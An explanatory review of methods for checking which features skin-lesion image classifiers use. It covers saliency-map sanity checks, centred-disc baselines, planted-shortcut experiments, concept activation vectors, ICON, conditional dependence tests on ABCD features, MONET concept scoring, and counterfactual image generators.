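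Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that, conversely, a useless method can pass the randomisation check. The usual similarity index measures how two maps vary together, patch by patch. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so noise gets an almost perfect score on the check. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. They also note that randomising only the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of skin, no later layer can use it, and a correct map should leave that patch dark both before and after randomisation.

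*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. Given these two critiques, even "necessary" seems too strong for a test on images with a single central object. The tests are still a useful warning against judging a map by its looks.

### A disc in the middle of the picture

Many studies measure how well a map matches the lesion's outline and treat a good match as evidence that the network is using the lesion. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, compared this match with that of a baseline that ignores the photograph. The baseline is a disc of fixed size in the centre of the picture, with its size set from the average area of the lesions.

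They took 300 dermoscopic images from HAM10000 and made three kinds of saliency map with a modern convolutional network. They kept the top fifth of each map's highlight and measured its overlap with the lesion as Nunnari's group had, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered.

| Method | Overlap with the lesion |
|---|---|
| Fixed centred disc | 0.4745 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.3512 |
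| Score-CAM | 0.3351 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2531 |

The disc scored higher than all three. In the version they first submitted to the journal, Pınar and colleagues concluded from such overlaps that the network relied on the lesion rather than on artefacts around it, and called this critical for clinical credibility. They withdrew the claim in the published paper and added that other studies have presented overlaps of 0.4 to 0.5 as evidence of attention to the lesion, even though a disc scores as high.

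Their further claim that the evidence now points the other way goes too far, because a low overlap score does not prove that the network relied on the surroundings. The disc has about the right size by design, while the size of the highlighted region depends on the cut-off. If a lesion fills 30% of the picture and the highlight fills 10%, all of it inside the lesion, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33, which is lower than the disc's score.

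Human judges can be misled in the same way. In the study by Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, Eigen-CAM produced rectangles that inevitably covered much of each lesion's border. These rectangles agreed at least partially with the dermatologists' border grades in 87% of gradings, compared with 80% for Grad-CAM++, one of the two methods the dermatologists liked best. The researchers accept that the rectangles' agreement may be a coincidence.

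### Where is not what

As the blue-whitish veil example showed, several features can share the same pixels, so even a correct map does not identify which one the network used. Three neural networks might all respond to the upper left of a lesion, one to its blue colour, another to an atypical pigment network, and a third to the coarse texture that one brand of camera gives to dark areas. Their maps could be identical, but only the first two would be using a feature that a dermatologist might recognise as a sign.

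*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example with birds. Maps for different species are almost identical because they usually highlight the head or upper body, even though the species differ in colour, texture and shape. The viewer has to guess which of these features the network used. A dermatologist who knows what melanomas look like will naturally guess a clinical sign.

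As with the sepia-toned photographs, lighting has no single location for a map to show. Imagine a network whose melanoma logit is just the average brightness of the photograph's $N$ pixels:

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i.$$

Suppose a network's output is the mean brightness of an image's $N$ pixels. The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is blank. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel $x_i/N$, which produces a faint copy of the photograph, brightest on pale skin and darkest on the lesion. A viewer would probably conclude that the network relied on the skin around the lesion. But the network responds equally to a change in brightness anywhere in the image, and its output could be due to the lighting.

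*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that saliency maps may lead people to give too little weight to anything that is not highlighted. Participants who saw the maps more often mentioned features such as legs, tails and outlines, while those who saw no maps more often mentioned colour and background. In dermatology, that could mean giving too little weight to the colour of the whole image.

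### Thirty networks with similar scores

A saliency map describes one network, and another network with the same accuracy may produce a different map. Young and colleagues trained 30 networks with the same basic Inception design to separate melanomas from nevi in HAM10000, but varied the training settings and the random selection of images. The networks' average AUC was 0.85, with little variation, on 200 melanomas and 200 nevi kept out of training.

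The researchers then chose three networks with the same AUC and compared their Grad-CAM and SHAP maps of the same lesions. The maps differed by about 20% on a standard similarity index. Randomising selected layers of one network had lowered the index by 2 to 23% for Grad-CAM, so switching to another network with the same AUC changed the maps about as much as the most damaging randomisation.

In one example, the first network correctly classified a lesion as melanoma with a probability of 0.999, and the second classified it as a nevus with a probability of 0.996. The second network's maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that this network had learned to use the corners as a shortcut. Their suspicion is reasonable, and one could test it by painting over the corners and running the network again.

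The 30 networks also made different mistakes, so they probably did use somewhat different features, and the disagreement between their maps is not necessarily a fault in the maps. One network's maps therefore can't show what features "deep learning" uses in general, and a retrained version of a product can't be assumed to use the same features as the old one. Maps can also differ for worse reasons. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, cites earlier work in which imperceptible changes to an image altered its saliency map.

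### Can a map expose a shortcut that nobody suspects?

The dark corners were easy to recognise because dermatologists already know about them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, from which the network had to estimate the patient's stage of development, one shortcut was a hospital tag pasted onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. The others were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

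They checked whether the networks had learned to use the shortcut by adding it to images that did not have it. They classed a network as dependent on the shortcut if this changed its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They therefore knew which networks depended on the shortcut, information that studies of skin lesions usually lack.

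The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The first two columns compare each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the two networks' maps of images without a tag. A score of 1 means two maps are identical. The researchers describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Method | Dependent network, tag present | Normal network, tag present | Dependent and normal networks compared, no tag |
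|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. The first column is encouraging because the maps highlighted the tag when the network depended on it. But the second column is nearly as high for some methods, so their maps also highlighted the tag when the network hardly used it. Part of this match may come from areas that are dark in both these maps and the ideal map. Even so, a highlighted ruler on a skin photograph is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears.

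The last column represents a user who does not suspect the tag and happens to inspect only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. That is plainly right for guided backpropagation, since the two networks' maps were very similar. The other methods' maps were only weakly similar, so they did change. But a user with only one network has nothing to compare it with, and equally good networks can produce different maps anyway. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and gives a more hopeful assessment of whether some explanations can help detect unknown shortcuts.

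None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background. On skin photographs, differences between cameras or clinics may be just as hard to see.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For a classifier that depended on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3, a neutral rating, with SmoothGrad maps. Warning participants about possible shortcuts did not lower the median further. It fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and who saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut itself.

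### When dermatologists approve of the highlights

*Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* (Tera, Chinthaginjala and colleagues, 2026) makes the inference that these experiments call into question. Its system classified HAM10000 images with a reported accuracy of 95.94%. Dermatologists assessed the pixels with the highest attributions in integrated-gradients maps of 500 test cases, and judged that 89.4% of these pixels represented clinically meaningful criteria, such as asymmetry, irregular borders and pigment distribution. The paper concludes that the classifier attended to medical characteristics and not to spurious correlations.

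A saliency map can mislead by explaining only part of the system that makes the diagnosis. In one system, a ResNet-50 network turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and other software adds 305 measurements of colour, texture and shape. A selection procedure usually keeps only 150 to 200 of these 2,353 features, and three sets of decision trees then vote on the diagnosis. The integrated-gradients maps explain the ResNet-50's output rather than the vote, so they could highlight a region whose features the selection procedure had removed.

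The 89.4% also needs a comparison. Almost any dark pixel in a melanoma can count as part of its "pigment distribution", and asymmetry is a property of the whole lesion rather than of any one pixel. If the dermatologists would also have approved of 85% of pixels chosen at random from the lesions, 89.4% would mean very little. In a proper control, the dermatologists would grade the real maps mixed with centred discs, random patches of lesion and maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, without knowing which was which. Only a clearly higher score for the real maps would suggest that the trained network contributed to the result.

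Tera and colleagues offer other support, but it doesn't fill this gap. Dermatologists' ratings of the system's interpretability rose from 2.8 to 4.3 out of 5 when they received the maps, but this shows only that the maps were persuasive. Seven explanation methods also agreed closely about a bright spot in a corner, but methods that all respond to the same edges will agree whatever the network has learned.

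The most useful evidence is that the system's confidence fell by 80 percentage points when the researchers hid that corner. Something there evidently mattered, unless the covering itself caused the drop. The researchers interpret the spot as an irregular border or a sudden change of colour. The description does not make clear whether the spot lay in a corner of the lesion or of the photograph, and photographs often have dark corners.

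*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, builds such controls into its design. It compares saliency maps with a simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier, and it also makes maps with randomised networks. To test whether the classifier uses a tumour, the study fills in the tumour from the surrounding tissue and measures how far the score drops. It then subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the score falls by 2.0 for the tumour and by an average of 0.3 for the other regions, the remaining 1.7 is attributed to the tumour.

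For a skin lesion, the equivalent test would be to fill in the part of the image where the map is brightest and compare the drop in the model's score with the drop from filling in other patches of the same lesion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that such tests are sensitive to patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether the score is for the predicted diagnosis or the true one.

### What a map can refute

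Saliency maps can still be useful. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests, and both Grad-CAM and SHAP maps changed when Young and colleagues randomised their skin-lesion networks. The planted-shortcut experiment also showed that maps can help confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, provided the user examines images containing it and produces maps for the diagnosis that the shortcut makes the network more likely to give.

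Saliency maps are also better for refuting a claim than for proving one. Suppose a company claims that its classifier uses only the lesion. A thousand maps with highlights on the lesion would not prove this, because the network might still be using the overall lighting. But a single map with a strong highlight in the corner would count against the claim if hiding that corner changed the diagnosis. Pınar and colleagues show an image that could be tested this way, an actinic keratosis for which the brightest part of the Score-CAM map lay in the corners of the image and did not overlap the lesion.

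The second step, changing the image, is essential. Attia and Mukherjee report that measurement rulers dominated their attribution maps until they suppressed the rulers. Their network may have used the rulers to diagnose lesions, or the maps may have highlighted the rulers' sharp black lines even though the network didn't use them, much like the tag in the X-ray maps.

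## Do classifiers use the signs that dermatologists use?

Some classifiers' melanoma scores vary with the shape of the lesion's outline, which the ABCD rule also includes. The evidence that classifiers use other clinical signs is much weaker, and comes mainly from methods that test a trained network for a named feature, or concept, such as "blue-whitish veil". These methods involve less guesswork than saliency maps, where the viewer has to decide which of several overlapping features a highlight refers to. But clinical signs tend to occur together, so a network that uses one can appear to use the others as well.

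### From a linear probe to a concept activation vector

The simplest of these methods is the linear probe. Researchers collect photographs that dermatologists have labelled as showing or not showing a veil, run them through the network, and record one layer's activations, the numbers $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that it passes on. They then fit a weighted sum of those numbers to the labels:

$$P(\text{veil}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j v_j h_j)}}.$$

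Fitting the probe changes only $b$ and the weights $v_j$, not the network. If the probe predicts the veil correctly in new photographs, the layer encodes the veil, but the network may not use it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on language models in which researchers removed an encoded property from the activations and the predictions often stayed the same.

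Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to connect the concept to the output. The method also starts with images that do and don't show the sign. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average 3 and 2 for photographs with a veil and 1 and 1 for photographs without one. The direction from the second group to the first is (2, 1), and this is the concept activation vector for the veil. (The original version fits a linear classifier to separate the groups and takes the direction at right angles to its boundary. Taking the difference between the averages is a later variant.)

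The next step is to test whether moving in this direction would raise the melanoma score. For each photograph $x$ in a set of melanomas, the computer calculates

$$S(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial z_{\text{melanoma}}}{\partial h_j},$$

where $v$ is now the concept activation vector. If the two derivatives for one photograph are 0.5 and −0.4, then $S$ = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so a small step towards "veil" would raise the logit. If $S$ is positive for 70 of 100 photographs, the veil's score is 0.7. A score of 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect.

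The score measures how often the logit would rise, not by how much. Among 100 photographs, seventy tiny increases give the same 0.7 as seventy large ones. The score also depends on the layer. In a network like Inception v3, the logit is a weighted sum of the last 2,048 numbers, so the derivatives at that layer are the same for every photograph, and any sign that has an effect scores exactly 0 or 1. Researchers can use earlier layers, but Rane and colleagues note that adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept.

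Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) brought the concept-vector method to dermatology in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. Moving along a concept vector changes the classifier's activations directly, and it may be that no photograph would produce the new activations. Methods that generate images avoid this problem by changing the picture instead.

### Testing the ABCD rule

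*Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), by Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, describes a test that needs only the images, their diagnoses and the classifier's scores. Asymmetric lesions will get higher melanoma scores from any decent classifier, even one that ignores asymmetry, because more of them are melanomas. The test therefore compares lesions with the same diagnosis. If a melanoma's score still depends on how asymmetric it is, the diagnosis can't explain the difference, and the researchers infer that the classifier uses asymmetry. In symbols, they test whether

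$$X \not\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y,$$

meaning that the feature $X$ and the score $\hat{Y}$ are still related once the diagnosis $Y$ is known.

They ran three statistical tests of this kind and counted a feature as used if at least two were positive. The simplest takes each lesion's feature value and score, subtracts the averages for its diagnosis, and measures the correlation between the remainders. It then shuffles the values a thousand times to estimate how strong a correlation chance would produce. The other two tests can also detect relationships that do not follow a straight line.

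Reimers and colleagues retrained versions of two prize-winning systems. The first produced nine classifiers for melanoma and six for seborrhoeic keratosis. These classifiers use three network designs and otherwise differ only in how they combine the scores for altered copies of each image, so nine positive results are closer to three independent ones. The second system, a reduced version of the 2019 ISIC competition winner, is a set of five networks that together produce one output for each of eight diagnoses. The table shows how many classifiers or outputs used each feature, as judged by the two-out-of-three rule.

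| Feature | Melanoma classifiers (of 9) | Keratosis classifiers (of 6) | Outputs of the 2019 system (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of outline | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Irregularity of outline | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Number of dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 9 | 5 | 8 |

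These counts come from the individual test results that Reimers and colleagues published. In their text, they count one more melanoma classifier and one more keratosis classifier as using dermoscopic structures.

The first two rows are the best evidence that classifiers use something dermatologists score, but they concern only the outline. Border irregularity is measured as $4\pi A/P^2$, where $A$ is the lesion's area and $P$ its perimeter. The value is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and lower still for a ragged shape. This differs from the border score in the dermoscopic ABCD rule, which reflects how much of the edge is abrupt. Both rows fit the erasure experiments by Bissoto's group, in which networks did well when given only a lesion's silhouette.

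Reimers and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the classifiers do not use colour and suggest that neural networks may favour shape over colour. Their colour feature is the number of colours present from a list of six, and a colour counts even if it appears in only one pixel. A network could respond strongly to a large blue-grey area without its score depending on this number. All three tests were also positive for colour in the 2019 system's melanoma output.

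The feature for dermoscopic structures is also crude, because it counts how many of five kinds appear without recording whether a pigment network is typical or atypical. The linear test was positive for only four of the 23 classifiers and outputs, while one of the nonlinear tests was positive for 20. Reimers and colleagues suggest that having many structures makes a lesion harder to classify but doesn't make any particular diagnosis more likely. The count may also hide opposite effects, because milia-like cysts (small white or yellowish dots) suggest a seborrhoeic keratosis and streaks suggest a melanoma.

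A positive result gives little information about how much a feature matters. Most of the tests used the 10,015 images of HAM10000. With that many images, the linear test is positive even if a feature explains only 0.07% of the variation in scores among images with the same diagnosis.

The test can also attribute one feature's effect to another. To check for this, the researchers included four features that should be irrelevant, such as the lesion's angle in the picture. Only three of the 92 results were positive (the researchers report two in their text). But two of the three concerned the image's position in the ISIC archive, which seemed to influence the 2019 system's outputs for melanoma and nevus. A classifier can't read this position from a photograph, but images from the same source are numbered consecutively, so the system probably responded to something else that differed between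 sources.

Asymmetry could produce a false result in the same way. If advanced melanomas tend to be both asymmetric and blue-grey, a network that uses only the blue-grey colour will still give asymmetric melanomas higher scores. Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis doesn't remove this problem, because melanomas differ from one another in many ways at once.

The same caution applies to the lower half of the table. A network that seems to use the patient's age may be responding to sun damage or body hair. Reimers and colleagues measured skin colour from a square of ten by ten pixels in the top left corner of the image, so their measurement would include any tint from the lamp. They regard all four features as biases, although a doctor would consider a patient's age too.

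### Scoring images for signs that nobody has labelled

Few images have labels for dermoscopic structures, so the tests of these structures could use only 2,594 images. MONET, short for "medical concept retriever", is a model from the University of Washington and Stanford that automatically scores images for named concepts. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), the team trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of dermatology images and texts from research articles and medical textbooks. They started from CLIP, the general-purpose model that was also PanDerm's teacher.

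MONET has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers, $u$, and another that turns a text into a list of the same length, $t$. Training pulls the lists for an image and its own text together and pushes apart those for mismatched pairs. To score a photograph for ulceration, the software compares the photograph's list with the list for a phrase containing "ulcer", typically by the angle between them:

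$$s = \frac{u \cdot t}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}.$$

A higher value means the photograph is more like the pictures that authors described with such words. Nobody has to label ulcers, and the user can type in a new concept at any time.

The Allen School says MONET's accuracy is comparable to that of models trained on images with concept labels. In the team's first evaluation, MONET's average AUC across 21 clinical concepts was 0.77. At that level, MONET can't reliably tell whether a particular lesion has a given sign, but it can reveal differences between groups of thousands of images.

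The team used MONET to compare malignant and benign images in the ISIC archive. Ulcers and erosions were more common in the malignant images, as expected. Orange stickers were more common in the benign ones, probably because doctors often used them with children, whose moles are mostly harmless. Reimers's coloured patches also came largely from a study of moles in children. The MONET comparison shows that such objects predict the diagnosis in the archive, and Reimers's result suggests that classifiers have learned this association.

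*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a post by MONET's developers, explains that they wanted to inspect existing diagnostic models rather than build another. It also reports that the link between a concept and malignancy can differ between hospitals. Redness was the clearest case, as lesions in red images tended to be malignant in Barcelona but benign in Vienna.

The team trained a network on each hospital's images and tested it on the other's. The AUC of the Vienna network fell from 0.885 on Vienna images to 0.707 on Barcelona images. In one group of similar images that MONET labeled with words such as "erythema" (redness) and "salmon", the Vienna network classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. In a group labeled as pinkish and red, the Barcelona network classified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

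The networks could have made these errors because they had learned each hospital's link between redness and cancer, or because the two hospitals' images contained different proportions of cancers. About half of the Barcelona images were malignant, compared with 18% of the Vienna images. A network trained in Vienna would therefore tend to answer "benign" too often in Barcelona, and one trained in Barcelona would tend to answer "malignant" too often in Vienna, even if neither used redness. Changing only the redness of the photographs would distinguish the two explanations.

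The team also tested the method on networks with a known fault, which they created by training the networks on images in which a chosen concept, such as a crust, appeared only in malignant lesions. The method then ranked concepts as explanations for the errors in each group of similar images. A trial counted as a success if the chosen concept was among the top three for at least one group with many errors. The success rate was 89% with MONET and 66% with CLIP. This measure is generous, because each trial had about 20 such groups.

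### A microscope the network had never encountered

Rane and colleagues tested whether probes and concept vectors can distinguish the features a network uses from those it only encodes. They removed every photograph with a visible microscope lens from the 2019 ISIC images, trained a network on most of the rest, and pasted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma photographs held out for testing. The training images contained no visible lens, so the network could not have learned to associate one with melanoma.

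They varied the share of melanoma photographs with a lens from 10% to 90%, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, reaching as much as 12% of the total for all 18 concepts and diagnoses, compared with 5.6% under an equal division. Two kinds of concept vector also gave the lens high scores, but these fluctuated. The network was the same throughout, so the changes came entirely from the choice of test images.

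For example, suppose a network does not respond to lenses and its melanoma logit is $2h_1$, where $h_1$ measures irregular pigment and averages 3 in melanomas and 1 in benign lesions. In the test images, every photograph with a lens shows a melanoma, so $h_1$ averages 3 in that group. If a tenth of the photographs without a lens show melanomas, $h_1$ averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 in the other group. The "lens" vector therefore points along $h_1$. A step in that direction raises the melanoma logit for every image, so the lens gets a perfect score of 1 although it has no effect on the network.

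ICON, the method that Rane and colleagues propose, considers all the concepts together. A layer's activations vary from image to image, and ICON divides this variation into shares:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1.$$

Here $\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share assigned to concept $k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that no concept explains. The list of concepts also includes the diagnoses.

The calculation first finds the weighted mixture of concepts and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts this pair, looks for the next pair in what remains, and stops when a new pair adds very little. Within each pair, the concept with the largest weight is credited with everything it can explain, and the next only with what is left. Suppose "melanoma" alone explains 30% of the variation, "lens" alone explains 20%, and the two together explain only 30%. If "melanoma"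 has the larger weight, it is credited with the full 30% and "lens" with nothing.

With this method, the lens accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the network's last two layers, whatever the correlation in the test images. The early layers encoded the lens because it was plainly visible in the pictures, but the later layers filtered it out. In networks trained on images with lenses, it remained important through to the output. Its share of the explained variation there rose to 43% for the network trained with lenses in 90% of its melanoma images. That network was seven percentage points more accurate with the lenses than without them, so it clearly used them.

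An unfamiliar object can change a network's output, as may happen with the grey squares used in occlusion, so a lens might affect even a network that never learned about lenses. The first test assumes that it doesn't. This needs checking, and Rane and colleagues could do so by comparing the untouched network's scores for the same photographs with and without the lens.

ICON's rule for dividing credit avoids false alarms but may miss real shortcuts. If nearly every melanoma in the test images has a ruler beside it and the network uses the ruler, "melanoma" may still get most of the credit. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON only measures correlations, and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

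### The unexplained share

The concept list contained nine diagnoses and nine artefacts, including rulers, plasters and the pasted lens. Together, these concepts left about 80% or more of the variation unexplained in every hidden layer of these skin networks. At the output, they left about 55% unexplained in the network trained without lenses and 42% in a network trained with lenses in 40% of its melanoma images.

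A probe or concept vector gives no such figure. Someone who tested only for rulers and plasters might find a high score for rulers and conclude that rulers explain the network, when most of its activity depends on something else. ICON shows that something is missing, but not what. It could be features left off the list, or listed features that the network encodes in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

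Clinical signs could account for some of the unexplained share, because the list contained none. For example, a melanoma with a blue-whitish veil may score much higher than one without. Adding the signs from the seven-point checklist would show how much of the unexplained share they account for. The share credited to "melanoma" is also hard to interpret, because it covers every feature that goes with the diagnosis, including artefacts that nobody labelled.

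### Who decides whether a sign is there?

Most of these methods depend on people to label which photographs show a sign. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, calls such labels costly and subjective. In October 2026, *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* showed how much these labels can vary with skin tone in SkinCon, the subset of Fitzpatrick17k with concept labels.

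The study compared photographs of the same disease on light and dark skin, so differences in which diseases patients had cannot explain the result. The odds that a photograph had the label "erythema" were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if half of the light-skin photographs of a disease have the label, about 15% of the dark-skin ones do. Labels for areas of darker and lighter pigment were more common on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. There was no clear difference for papules (small bumps) and scale, which do not depend on colour.

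Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the dermatologists probably missed some of it. The differences in pigment may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves dark marks on darker skin. Experts also seem to disagree about redness. Of 643 photographs that SkinCon labels as having no erythema, 188 have captions in another dataset that mention redness or a similar colour. Some of these may be differences of wording, since a writer can call a bump red without meaning erythema. There were too few photographs to show whether SkinCon misses redness more often on dark skin.

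The researchers then trained a network to predict these concepts and a broad diagnosis. They did not give it anyone's skin type, but its predictions for new photographs followed the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema. A doctor who checked the network's predictions against the original labels would find good agreement and might miss the problem.

Software for finding labelling errors did not help. Such programs typically flag a label when it differs from a trained network's prediction, but this network was trained on the same labels. The study tested three programs on the photographs whose captions mention redness that SkinCon does not record. Their AUCs were 0.65, 0.63 and 0.48, while guessing from the name of the disease alone gave 0.72. One program was three to four times as likely to flag an erythema label on dark skin as on light skin. Dark skin already had few erythema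 labels, and removing the flagged ones would leave even fewer.

Labels like these would also distort a concept vector for redness. Photographs labelled "erythema" would show lighter skin, on average, than those without the label, so the vector would point partly from dark skin to light. A classifier that used skin tone and ignored redness could then get a high score for redness.

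## What do altered images reveal about the features a classifier uses?

Experiments with altered images show that making a lesion darker usually raises its melanoma score. Two research groups found this in nearly every classifier they tested, although they altered the images in quite different ways. One of the groups also found that some classifiers respond to hair, skin texture and the tint of the whole picture. The main difficulty is that software rarely changes one feature without changing others, so it can be hard to tell which change affected the score.

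### Why change the picture?

Altering only the blue-whitish veil in an image of a melanoma can show that a classifier uses the veil. Comparing melanomas with and without a veil is not enough, because other features tend to accompany it.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures of a single coloured bar. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so a network could have used colour as a shortcut. The researchers then switched only the colour of each test bar. The network's answers stayed the same, which means it had learned to ignore colour, yet the concept-vector score for colour was 1.0, the maximum.

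They also tried a more extreme training set, in which the colours matched the labels 99% of the time. Switching the colour then changed the output by 0.58 on average, out of a maximum of 1. The concept-vector score was again 1.0, so it did not distinguish a network that used colour from one that ignored it.

Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a feature $C$ as

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big],$$

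where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means that someone has put the feature into the picture. Suppose adding a veil to three photographs raises their melanoma probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 0.8. The effect is the average rise, 0.2.

The experiments with surgical ink and scale bars were interventions of this kind. Ink is easy to add because it lies beside the lesion, but a pigment network is part of the lesion, so adding one also changes the lesion's colour and texture. Researchers therefore use generative models, networks that produce images, to make changes that look natural.

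Generative models learn from photographs in which features occur together and can reproduce those combinations. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model asked to add a bicycle to a street may also add a car. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) reports a test in which a generator that was supposed to replace the water around a boat with grass also altered the faces of the people on board.

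Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. A feature that must matter, such as the diagnosis itself, should have a large effect, and a meaningless feature assigned at random should have almost none. A generator that fails either check probably produces wrong results, but one that passes both may still produce wrong results for other features.

### Five classifiers, ten generators

The most detailed study of this kind on skin lesions is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published it under a new title, which begins *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. The team examined five classifiers using images of melanomas and benign lesions that resemble them.

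| Classifier | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A reproduction of the 2017 Stanford classifier | Clinical and dermoscopic |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic classifier; Europe approved a later version | Clinical |
| Scanoma | A smartphone app | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | A smartphone app | Unknown |
| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller copy of the winner of the 2020 ISIC competition | Dermoscopic |

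The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of the image, so each diagnosis took 720 runs. DeGrave and colleagues retrained a version with three networks to make the work feasible. They extracted the two apps' networks from the installation files.

They trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two image collections, ten in all. One collection was the 20,260 dermoscopic images of melanomas and look-alikes in the 2019 ISIC set, and the other was 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. A generator takes a photograph and a target score, and returns an altered photograph that should get that score from the classifier. Such an image is called a counterfactual. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

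$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 3\,L_{\text{same}} + L_{\text{target}}.$$

The first part is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the altered images from real photographs. The middle part keeps the altered image close to the original. It is high if the generator changes a photograph whose score already equals the target, or if it cannot turn an altered photograph back into the original. The last part is high when the classifier's score differs from the target.

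DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by judgement, lowering it from the 100 used by the method's inventors until people could see the differences. With a larger weight, the generator makes smaller changes, possibly too small to notice. The study therefore identified features that can move the score when the changes are large enough to see. The classifiers may also respond to subtler features.

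The generator produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The researchers compared the two versions with each other rather than with the original, so any change the generator made to every image would appear in both and cancel out.

### Does the generator change only what matters?

In the original method, the discriminator compared altered images with real images that had similar scores. This encouraged the generator to add features common in high-scoring images, even features the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it compared altered images with real images regardless of their scores.

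They tested the change with red dots. They trained a classifier on images without dots, so it could not have learned to associate dots with melanoma. Then they put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. The new version left the dot unchanged, but the original version altered it when moving an image between benign and malignant, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier used the dot.

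DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every feature that differs between the two versions matters to the classifier. The red-dot test does not quite establish this, because a dot in the corner is independent of the rest of the picture, while a lesion's features are related to one another. If very dark lesions in real photographs nearly always have several colours, a generator that darkens a lesion may have to add colours to keep it realistic, even if the classifier responds only to the darkness. The classifier's change of answer confirms that the differences together have an effect. Each one probably matters, but the test does not confirm that individually.

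### Two dermatologists name the differences

A person must still identify what has changed in counterfactual images. Two board-certified dermatologists, both members of the research team, first rejected images with visible flaws. The team also required the two altered versions in each pair to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and kept a photograph only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs of altered images across the five classifiers.

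The two dermatologists worked separately, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then turned those descriptions into a list to choose from for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

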